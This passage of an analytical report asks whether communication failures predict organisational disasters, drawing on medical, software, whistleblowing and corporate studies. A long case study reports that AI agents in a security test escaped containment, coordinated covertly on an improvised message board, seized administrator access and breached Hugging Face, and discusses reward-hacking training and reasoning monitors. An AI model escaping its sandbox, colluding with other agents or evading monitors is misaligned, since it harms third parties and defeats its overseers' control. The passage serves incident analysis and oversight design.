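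Their estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of the harm came through worse communication. Rudeness lowered information-sharing by 0.51 on a standardised scale, and each one-unit increase in information-sharing was associated with a 0.47-unit increase in diagnostic performance. Multiplying the two gives a 0.24 drop in diagnostic performance, about 45% of rudeness's total effect. The same calculation attributes about a third of the effect on procedures to help-seeking. Both shares are very uncertain. The 0.24 drop, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.49.

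These shares are also less trustworthy than the main result, because the researchers randomised the rudeness but not the information-sharing. The same judges scored both communication and diagnosis, so they may have rated a team's communication more highly because it reached the right diagnosis. The main result is also somewhat less certain than it seems, because the comparison of average scores treated the 72 people as independent, although the researchers randomised them as 24 teams and teammates worked on the same patient.

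Rudeness itself may not have caused the damage, according to a critique on GeriPal, a blog by clinicians. The expert's remarks also implied, for example, that he expected little of Israeli staff, which might have unsettled people even if he had said it politely.

Later trials give mixed support. The blog gutsandgrowth quotes the abstract of a follow-up by the same group, which again found worse teamwork after rude remarks (4.04 against 4.43). Training intended to make people less easily distracted prevented most of the harm. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing* describes a 2020 trial by Johnson and colleagues in which 58 nurses practised resuscitation in small teams. Rudeness made no significant difference to their overall scores for resuscitation or teamwork. However, 66% of the teams exposed to it gave two electric shocks, a major breach of the protocol, and none of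 the other teams did. Despite the large difference in this one error, the overall scores count against the idea that rudeness reliably worsens teamwork.

Rudeness may also cause errors without blocking communication. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* describes a trial by Katz and colleagues in which trainee anaesthetists took part in a simulated operation where the patient began to bleed internally. 91% of the trainees passed when the surgeon was polite, but only 64% passed when the surgeon was rude to the nurses, though never to the trainees. The pass rate was lower largely because trainees failed to recognise the problem. They may have thought less clearly after watching the surgeon insult someone else.

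### A better handover in nine hospitals

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tests a programme to improve how doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. The study took place on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard handover beforehand. The programme, I-PASS, is named after the five things a handover should contain: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so that misunderstandings come out before the outgoing doctor leaves.

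The hospitals handed out a checklist. Trainee doctors also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. The programme included a computer course and a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. The researchers counted errors for six months before the programme was introduced and for six months afterwards, at the same time of year.

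Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Handovers became more complete but took hardly any longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

Every hospital adopted the programme, so the study lacked the control group that a randomised trial would have had to show whether hospital care was improving anyway. Other changes between the two periods, such as staffing, new software or another safety campaign, could have contributed to the fall. The Hospitalist (2015) concluded for this reason that the study could not establish cause. The nine hospitals started in three waves, which makes it less likely that one national event explains the result, but the analysis compared each hospital only with its own past, not with hospitals still waiting to start.

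Harm that no one could have prevented, such as an unforeseeable reaction to a drug, hardly changed (3.0 cases per 100 admissions before the programme and 2.8 after). Starmer and colleagues had a good argument that this supported crediting the programme, since the figure would probably have fallen too if the staff collecting the data had simply become less thorough. But the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had begun. Two doctors who didn't know then classified each incident, and they agreed only 70% of the time before discussing their differences.

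Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though handovers improved at all of them. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates contributed almost two-thirds of the overall drop in the number of errors, and without them the error rate fell by about 13%. They may have had the most room to improve. Medication errors, nearly half of the total, did not fall significantly. A category for "other and multifactorial" errors accounted for 40% of the drop in the overall rate, and it is hard to see what a better handover prevented there. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero, which looks more like a change in how staff recorded or classified them than an effect of better handovers.

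Later studies have mostly confirmed that the programme improves handovers, but it is less clear that patients always benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine targeted elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications such as urinary infections did not change significantly. Many things besides handovers affect readmissions, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. Staff also slip back into old habits, and *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls maintaining compliance the programme's most evident limitation.

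### From a ward to a company

The experiments are good evidence that teams make more errors when their members don't share what they know. The hidden-profile studies are the strongest evidence, because the researchers controlled who knew what. I-PASS provides weaker evidence of causation but shows a plausible benefit for real patients.

These experiments don't establish that an outsider could use poor communication to predict which organisation will fail. Before the I-PASS programme, the nine hospitals had between 10.8 and 56.3 errors per 100 admissions. The hospital with the highest rate improved its handovers and got down to 39.8, which was still more than three times the rate at the best hospital before that hospital had a standard handover. An inspector who assumed that better handovers meant fewer errors would have ranked these two hospitals in the wrong order. Their patients differed,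 and their nurses may have been better or worse at finding errors, but an inspector comparing companies would face the same difficulty.

Disasters also differ from the errors in these studies. About four in five of the errors that Starmer and colleagues counted before the programme did no harm, and the rest mostly hurt one patient at a time. An accident like Texas City happens only when several safeguards fail together, often after years of neglect. The experimenters changed communication themselves and measured the results within an hour or a few months, so they could not observe a slow decline across a company or test whether anyone would notice it in time to act.

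A company that wants fewer everyday errors can run its own experiment by improving how its teams pass on information, starting with a randomly chosen half, and checking whether those teams make fewer mistakes than the rest.

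## Staffing, ownership and reporting records as predictors

Most organisations keep records that could reveal something about their internal communication without interviews or surveys. A software company's archive shows who changed each piece of code, its personnel system shows which of those people have left, and its complaints hotline has a log. Every entry is dated, so a researcher can check that a warning sign came before a failure, and the records cover years with and without failures. However, they seldom give reasons, so a personnel system may list a resignation the same way whether the engineer was tired of being ignored or wanted to live nearer her parents.

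### Who built Windows Vista

Software engineers have long suspected that a program's faults reflect the organisation that built it. Fred Brooks pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* that N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so 32 engineers working on the same code form 496 pairs. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested this suspicion on Microsoft's Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code. They used eight measures of the people who worked on each of Vista's 3,404 components (compiled files) to predict which components would be prone to fail in the first six months after release.

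Three of the measures are counts: current engineers who had edited the component, engineers who had edited it but left the company before the release, and total edits. The other five describe where in the hierarchy the work took place. The researchers defined a component's owner as the person whose staff had made more than 75% of its edits, and recorded how far down the hierarchy that person sat. An owner near the top may never have read the code, and so may be less able to judge a risky repair than one who works close to it. The researchers also counted the units that had made more than 10% of the edits.

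In their invented example, engineers from a company's three units edited one component 250 times. The first unit made 200 of the edits, the second 40 and the third 10, so two units passed the 10% threshold. A team leader two levels below the head of the first unit is the component's owner, because that leader's staff made 190 edits, or 76%. If they had made only 180, or 72%, ownership would have passed to someone higher up.

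The researchers fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of Vista's components, chosen at random, and used it to predict which of the rest were prone to fail. They repeated this 50 times. On average, 87% of the components the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone ones (its recall).

*Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues, 2015) repeated the study on part of a large database product. The table below compares the organisational models with models that used information about the code. Its Vista figures cover the whole product, so they differ slightly from those above.

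| What the model used | Vista: precision | Vista: recall | Database: precision | Database: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Changes to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Links to other components | 74.4% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Share of the code that tests cover | 83.8% | 54.4% | – | – |
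| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |

The organisational model did best on Vista. For every 100 failure-prone components, it missed 16 and raised about 13 false alarms, whereas the model that used code changes missed 20 and raised about 22. But the two models overlap, because both include the number of edits. In the database product, the number of edits had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of engineers, and Caglayan and colleagues note that both could count as measures of code change. Some of the organisational model's success may therefore reflect how much the code changed rather than how the company was organised.

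Nagappan and colleagues also compared the models with one another, but did not test whether adding the organisational measures improved a forecast that already used everything known about the code, which a company with all these records would want to know. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010) later got better results on Vista using only the code archive, by looking for components that engineers had changed repeatedly within a short period. Precision and recall were both well above 90%.

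In the database product, a count of the bugs found before release predicted defects better than the organisational measures did, and it flagged 99% of the defective code. Four of the seven organisational measures that Caglayan and colleagues could test predicted defects, one of them only marginally. The owner's place in the hierarchy and the number of units involved did not. They think their results differ from Vista's mainly because they predicted defects in single functions, which are much smaller than Vista's components. They could not test the effect of departures because no developer left during the period.

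Both studies compared parts of one product made by one company, so a manager could use such a model to decide which parts to test first, but an inspector could not use it to tell whether one company is more dangerous than another. The Vista test was also easier than a real forecast, because the model was fitted to data on problems in other Vista components, which nobody had before the release. A model fitted to an earlier version of Windows might have done worse.

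### When engineers leave

Departures were only one of the eight measures in the Vista study, and it was normal for few engineers to stay on the same component between releases. The average component that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows had 31 engineers, only two of whom had worked on it for the previous release.

Audris Mockus examined departures more directly in a 2010 study of a large telephone-switching system at Avaya. Customers were more likely to report defects in code after developers had left, but newcomers seemed to make no difference. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, suggests this may be because newcomers get simple tasks at first. He adds that code complexity mattered more than changes in the organisation, though those changes explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

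Two later studies had different results. In one, *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) applied Mockus's approach to Google's Chrome browser. After controlling for the number of developers who shared the code, they found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects.

Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, studied five projects and described their result as the opposite of Mockus's. In three of the five, parts of the program where newcomers had done more work needed more bug fixes for their size. The amount of work done by people who later left made no clear difference in any project. The researchers conclude that turnover harms quality. However, in four of the projects, the parts where long-standing developers had done more work also needed more fixes,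 so busy parts of a program may have more bugs whoever works on them. The researchers tried to separate these effects statistically but could not.

The difference between Avaya and Chrome may have arisen because Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome was growing fast. An engineer who has just lost her job may lack the time or desire to explain her code to a successor, but one who leaves a growing project may have finished the work and handed it over properly. A count of departures from a telephone company or an AI lab doesn't distinguish between these cases.

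Turnover is also too common to be much of a warning by itself. In the five open-source projects, which were all popular and successful, at least 80% of developers at any time had either just arrived or were about to leave. None of these studies recorded whether anyone explained the departures or said who would take over the work, so they are only indirect evidence about opaque personnel changes.

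### Looking for silos in the records

Damian Tamburri, Fabio Palomba and other software researchers use the term *community smell* for a pattern in how developers work together that tends to cause trouble later. One example is the *organisational silo*, in which parts of a project communicate with the rest only through one or two people. Another is the *lone wolf*, a developer who ignores colleagues' decisions.

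A program can search for silos by comparing two networks, one linking developers who change the same code and one linking developers who write to each other on the project's mailing list. Two people who keep changing the same file but never write to each other there may be in different silos, or they may talk in a shared office or on a chat service that the program has no data from.

In *Beyond Technical Aspects* (2021), Palomba, Tamburri and colleagues examined 117 releases of nine open-source systems and surveyed 162 of the developers. Information about community smells, such as silos, improved their predictions of how severe the code's design flaws would be. This supports the idea that silos do damage, but it doesn't show that they predict failures. Design flaws make code harder to maintain, but the code can still run for years without trouble.

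The distance between offices is a cruder sign of a silo, and the evidence conflicts. Mockus found that quality was lower at Avaya when developers worked in different places. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied Windows Vista in *Does distributed development affect software quality?* and, according to Caglayan and colleagues, found negligible differences in failures. Teams in different cities may talk every day, and an organisation chart or a list of offices won't show whether they do.

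### Who receives the report

The hospital comparison that Westrum cited to support his theory, in which the more open units recorded more errors, was a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn from mistakes. She had expected the better-led of eight nursing units in two hospitals to make fewer medication errors. To test whether their nurses were simply more willing to report mistakes, she sent in an observer who did not know the error counts. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each unit really made, but the study shows that a manager could make a serious mistake by rewarding the unit with the fewest reports.

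Companies show a similar pattern. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. This suggests that the number of reports does not mainly reflect how many problems a company has. Over half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety.

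CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. These associations are modest and don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less, so good management may have led to both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

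A company may also receive few complaints because its hotline doesn't work. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites a study in which Eugene Soltes ran into obstacles in 20% of his attempts to file a report.

Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have reason to worry when the allegations they receive rise sharply. Morrow and colleagues explain that staff could be losing confidence in their plant's own system for fixing problems, or no longer feel safe using it to raise concerns. Their survey fits this, since sites where staff rated safety culture lower had more allegations the next year. Kyle Welch draws the same distinction for companies in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right*, where he says that whistleblowers seeking outside help are a sign of more problems to come.

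The meaning of a rising count therefore depends on where the reports go. More internal reports may well be good news, because people report internally when they expect someone to listen. More external allegations are usually bad news, because going to a regulator is riskier for employees, who may have tried reporting internally first.

Suppose one plant has 200 internal reports and 2 allegations to the regulator in a year, while another plant of the same size has 20 internal reports and 10 allegations. An inspector who compared the totals, 202 and 30, might wrongly choose to visit the first plant, where only 1% of concerns went to the regulator, compared with a third at the second.

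An exception to the rule is repeated internal reports about the same problem, such as a faulty valve, which are a bad sign, particularly if earlier reports had no effect. Events outside the company can also affect reporting. Accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after a 2010 law offered rewards to people who went to the authorities, and the share of personnel complaints peaked in 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement. At nuclear plants, any member of the public may make an allegation, so a local campaign could raise the number without any change among the staff.

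A more serious difficulty is that CLS Blue Sky Blog reports no evidence that companies with busier hotlines had more or fewer reports to regulators. If a good internal channel kept concerns from going outside, we would expect fewer reports to regulators. Perhaps the two routes attract different people or complaints. An auditor should therefore look at both counts and not assume that one will fall when the other rises.

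### What employees write in public

Employees can also post anonymous reviews of their employer on websites such as Glassdoor. This is much less risky than going to a regulator, and most reviewers are not trying to expose anything. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) used these reviews to predict which companies would later commit violations. They identified words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later had violations than in reviews of similar companies that did not, and used those words to calculate a risk score for each company.

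Some of the words were direct, such as "harass" and "hazard". Others concerned pay, schedules or pressure, and "Thanksgiving" may have been a predictor because some employers make people work that day. For criminal violations, the words included "transparent", "opaque" and "bureaucracy". This fits the idea that blocked information is a warning sign, although a word count can't show whether reviewers were praising transparency or complaining about a lack of it.

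The text could reveal problems that the ratings missed. In 2012 an employee of the bank Wells Fargo wrote that "everyone lies about their numbers" but rated its culture and values at least four out of five. A year later, a newspaper exposed the bank's sales practices, which included opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Across companies, the ratings for aspects such as culture and senior management correlated with the overall rating at 0.66 to 0.84, so they are hard to tell apart, like the factors in the nuclear survey.

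The score for Wells Fargo rose from 2008 to 2013 and fell as the bank changed its practices. Campbell and Shang chose the bank because they already knew about the scandal, so the case is only an illustration. Their stronger evidence comes from data they held back when fitting the model. In that data, the reviews improved predictions of violations even after the model accounted for a company's size, industry, press coverage and earlier violations. Researchers have tested hardly any of the safety surveys this way.

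Earlier violations were still the best single predictor. But most companies have no violation in a given year, and past violations provide little information about them. The reviews were most useful for companies with little history of misconduct, and for predicting risk over a longer period. They also predicted later whistleblower complaints, which suggests that some problems appear in reviews before anyone reports them formally.

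It is less clear how far this applies to safety. The violations ranged from underpaying staff to breaching nuclear safety rules. Employees who complain about unpaid overtime have seen a wage violation themselves, so unsurprisingly their reviews predict a fine for it. A shop assistant's review is less likely to warn of an explosion at the company's refinery. The data also include only violations that the authorities caught.

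*Investigating the Role of Organisational Behaviour in Corporate Scandals* (Reader and Gillespie, 2024) analysed 3.8 million words by employees of 218 European companies and linked pressure to meet targets with a greater risk of scandal. Such pressure may cause misconduct, and it could also discourage people from passing on bad news, so mentions of it in reviews may be worth looking for.

In *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, Makridis and Zhou found that employees' overall ratings of their company fell by 0.20 standard deviations in the years when it was committing misconduct the public did not yet know about. The fall was mainly among employees who were older, in the same state as the headquarters, or more likely to be managers. An average over all staff could therefore hide a fall in ratings among the few who are in a position to know.

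### Enron's e-mail

E-mail should show more directly how communication changes before a crisis. Much of the research uses messages from Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, because a federal agency investigating the company published hundreds of thousands of them. Most came from the mailboxes of about 150 people, many of them senior managers.

Diesner, Frantz and Carley reported in 2005 that during Enron's crisis, employees who had not previously been in contact began writing to one another, and messages bypassed the formal chain of command. In 2009 Collingsworth and Menezes counted *cliques*, groups in which everyone had exchanged e-mails with everyone else. The number rose from about 100 to almost 800 roughly a month before the bankruptcy, and people increasingly kept messages within these groups.

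This came too late to be much of a warning, because by early November 2001 Enron had announced a large loss and the financial regulator was investigating. An earlier and more public sign was an opaque personnel change in August, when Jeffrey Skilling resigned after six months as chief executive and cited personal reasons. However, executives at sound companies also resign citing personal reasons.

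The rise in cliques could also have happened because worried people wrote to more colleagues than usual, even if they had not become more secretive. If every pair of employees is equally likely to be in contact, the expected number of three-person cliques is proportional to the cube of that likelihood. Twice as many contacts would then produce about eight times as many cliques.

Researchers found both patterns by looking back at one company they knew had collapsed. They did not use the patterns to predict outcomes at another company, which would have been difficult because healthy companies rarely publish their e-mail.

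A company could look for these patterns in its own archive, but its staff might behave differently once they knew. Vista's engineers didn't know that anyone was studying them, which Nagappan and colleagues rightly count as a strength of their study. Employees who know that a program is scoring their e-mail can phone each other instead. A team that is marked down when several units edit its code can send every change through one engineer's account, so that the archive shows a single owner. Managers whose bonus depends on a high number of internal reports can ask everyone to file one a month. Allegations to a regulator are harder to manipulate because the company doesn't control the count, but it can still frighten employees out of making them.

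## Incident reports from technology companies and AI labs

Unlike company records, incident reports can show why nobody acted on a warning, because investigators have asked the people involved. Technology companies usually investigate their own incidents, but government bodies investigated incidents at Uber and Microsoft. Their findings help in judging what OpenAI has published about a more recent incident.

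### Uber's test car and Microsoft's old key

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also named three failings at Uber: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against the complacency that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

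*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) describes cameras inside Uber's cars that filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The self-driving unit also had no dedicated safety manager. Nobody noticed the hazard because it was nobody's job to look, so this isn't quite a communication breakdown, in which someone notices a hazard and fails to pass it on. An inspector who asked employees whether managers listened to their concerns might have heard nothing alarming. The inspector would have learned more by asking how many hours of footage anyone had watched in the past month.

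The board's conclusion that Uber had a poor culture is less informative than its findings about oversight. The board seems to have inferred the poor culture largely from the failings that the culture is supposed to have caused, so the conclusion adds little that an inspector could have used beforehand. The board also blamed Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight, a failing unrelated to communication inside Uber.

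At Microsoft, information failed to reach the teams that needed it. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, using credentials forged with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft's engineers stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, and the company had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams that old keys were still in use. The State Department, one of the affected customers, discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft.

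The panel called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and wanted the chief executive and directors to take direct responsibility for changing it. It also criticised Microsoft's public statements. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key. By November it had told the panel that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the published version until March 2024, after repeated questions. Without an outside investigator, the public might have believed the explanation for much longer.

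### OpenAI and Hugging Face: who knew what

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own.) The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models were capable of. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

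Most of what outsiders know about the preceding weeks comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Around 26 May, while the company was training new models, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside one of OpenAI's services. The team also saw cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not name the team in the report or say whom the team told.

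On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents overloaded the service, and it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and, on 6 July, told the supplier about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by early on 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

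The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

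On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and this time they began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

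The way the two companies solved this resembles the hidden-profile experiments, because each had part of the evidence. When they were in contact on 17 July, nobody at OpenAI yet had a reason to ask about its own agents, so the companies did not put the evidence together until a later question about specific credentials.

### May: knowledge that stayed with one team

The May observation came more than six weeks before the breach. It led to a communication breakdown, but OpenAI does not explain how. The team may have told no one, told a manager who thought it unimportant, or recorded it somewhere that security staff did not look. OpenAI wrote that the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders in July, which fits all three possibilities. The remedy depends on which one happened, since giving staff a better place to file reports would not fix a manager's judgement.

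According to the technical report, the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and the internet access were available. Rebuilding the service deleted the old messages but did not change what the model had learned. Someone who knew on 5 July that agents had been doing this in training since May would have had good reason to doubt that repairing one service was enough.

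It is harder to say how alarming the observation should have seemed at the time. OpenAI later searched millions of records of its models' actions for similar behaviour. The team in May had seen one agent using the board and some instances of unauthorised access, presumably among many other oddities. Turner would have recognised the difficulty of picking out the signs that mattered.

### June: a judgement with the alert in hand

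By contrast, the June alert reached people who could have acted on it. They investigated and correctly identified both the test and the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) distinguishes between warning signs that OpenAI missed and those it failed to act on, and the June alert belongs to the second group. Encouraging people to speak up would have helped little, because the on-call staff already had the facts.

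OpenAI has not explained why staff let the run continue. ExploitGym requires agents to break into software, so staff may have taken an alert about agents probing a network as a sign that the test was working. The on-call staff may also have been unsure whether they had the authority to stop it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

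The evidence is too thin to call this an example of Vaughan's normalization of deviance. A group has to see a problem more than once to get used to it, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that the on-call staff in June knew about the earlier observations.

Comparing the June alert with the one on 19 July is more informative. Both came from security monitoring, and staff traced both to ExploitGym. They let the tests continue in June but stopped them in July, when the agents' activity was more serious and the company had dealt with a compromised service two weeks earlier. Staff evidently had some threshold for stopping a test, and the June activity fell below it. A written threshold might have been lower, and someone could at least have challenged it before the June alert.

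There was also a communication failure in June, which is easy to overlook next to the bad decision. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not. This was the second time the information had failed to reach them, and this time it apparently got lost among the incident responders. A decision that no action is needed can have this effect because it gives nobody a reason to pass on what the investigation found.

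### July: security or alignment?

On 5 July staff opened a security incident, and by the usual security standards they handled it well. They found the flaw, closed it and told the supplier within about a day. But the incident also concerned *alignment*, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. A security responder wants to know how an intruder got in and whether the flaw is fixed, while an alignment researcher would ask why the model tried to get in at all and whether it would try again.

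Revoking the credentials and blocking the route might have been enough if the intruder had been a human outsider, but OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, giving its own agents the same kind of task that had led them to compromise the service. OpenAI acknowledged in its 26 August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that staff had not yet understood the broader containment and alignment implications when the tests resumed.

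It also wrote in the technical report that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising it may require specialists from several teams. This failure is the most interesting of the three for anyone designing a warning system because it can happen without anyone hiding or misjudging anything. Staff send the problem to the team that normally handles that kind of problem, the team solves the part it understands, and everyone can reasonably believe the matter is closed. As with the Columbia engineers' request for photographs, the route a concern took affected what kind of problem people thought it was.

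An inspector could check for this in advance by describing a hypothetical incident that falls between two teams and asking each team who would take charge. If each team names the other, or each names itself, the company has a problem that counting messages or meetings would not reveal.

### Would better communication have been enough?

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI, which wrote only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An earlier response might have prevented the breach, or it might have been another repair like the one on 5 July.

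The best opportunity to prevent the breach was probably between 5 and 7 July, because the tests had already stopped and the only decision needed was not to restart them yet. Suppose better reporting had given the leaders a 90% chance of hearing what the team saw in May, and that if they heard it, there was a 50% chance they would have kept the tests stopped until alignment researchers had investigated. The breach would still have happened 55% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.5). How leaders would have responded therefore matters as much as whether they heard. The 50% may be too high, since the on-call staff in June knew about a message board and let the tests continue.

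Communication was also only one of several causes. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The tests lacked both the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Even perfect communication between teams would have fixed these problems only if someone had acted on the information.

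OpenAI puts a good deal of weight on those monitors. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one failure may do less well at detecting the next. The company also had an alert in June, two weeks before the breach, and it did not prevent the breach.

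### Staff accounts of pressure to release

Months before the breach, two employees had raised a broader concern with top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *The New York Times* saw e-mails in which they expressed this concern, and Business Standard carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

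The executives answered the warning and gave the schedule as their reason for going ahead, so the word "ignored" in the headline isn't quite right. This is closer to what happened at Texas City than to a lost message, and it is the kind of conflict between safety and schedule that tests a safety culture.

This is good evidence because the employees wrote before the breach, so hindsight cannot have influenced them, and because their complaint was specific and matched what OpenAI later acknowledged about the missing monitors. The executives' reply also helps explain why staff might have hesitated to stop a test in June, although nobody has shown that the on-call staff knew about the exchange or felt the same pressure.

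The account has weaknesses too. For what happened afterwards, it relies on employees who spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to talk. Executives at a large AI lab probably get many warnings, and newspapers report the ones that turned out to be right. The employees and outside security researchers who described a wider pattern of neglect did so after the breach had made such a pattern easy to believe in. Some of them had experienced it themselves, however. The researchers said that OpenAI had initially disregarded their reports of flaws that let them read employees' internal messages.

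*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same newspaper report, adds that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If so, at least one of these two decision-makers also had the company's wider goals to consider. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. That doesn't really answer the employees, who had already raised their concern internally and objected to what the company said in reply.

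### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledged in its August post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings "also contributed to this incident". It promised to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure would set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each is, which teams must respond, and who has the right to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

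The procedure looks well suited to the May failure. The list of behaviours includes unauthorised coordination between agents, and the procedure covers what employees notice as well as what automatic monitors detect. A team that saw the same behaviour again would have an explicit duty to report it. Naming several teams in advance should also make it less likely that security staff handle an alignment problem alone.

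OpenAI also changed how staff should handle alerts like the one in June. When the new monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that NASA placed on the Columbia engineers, because staff are now supposed to stop when they are uncertain.

It is less clear whether the rule would have stopped the June run. Responders that day established that the activity was real, so under the new rule they should have paused the run. But the rule applies to severe alerts from the systems that monitor a model's reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. The answer also depends heavily on how OpenAI grades severity, and it was still developing the grades in August. Most of the procedure, including the parts on ownership and decision rights,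 was written in the future tense.

None of these measures deals directly with pressure to release. A responder who pauses a test may delay a product, and a written rule won't help much if managers resent the people who use it. Kroll and colleagues made the same point about error budgets. After the breach, OpenAI did pause some training, keep its largest planned training run on hold and delay the release of its Astra model. At the Black Hat security conference in August, an OpenAI speaker said that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to improve detection and prevention, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. However, a company under investigation has strong reasons to behave this way for a while. A better test of the rules would be an ambiguous alert a week before a launch, when no one outside the company is paying attention.

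### Similar incidents at other labs

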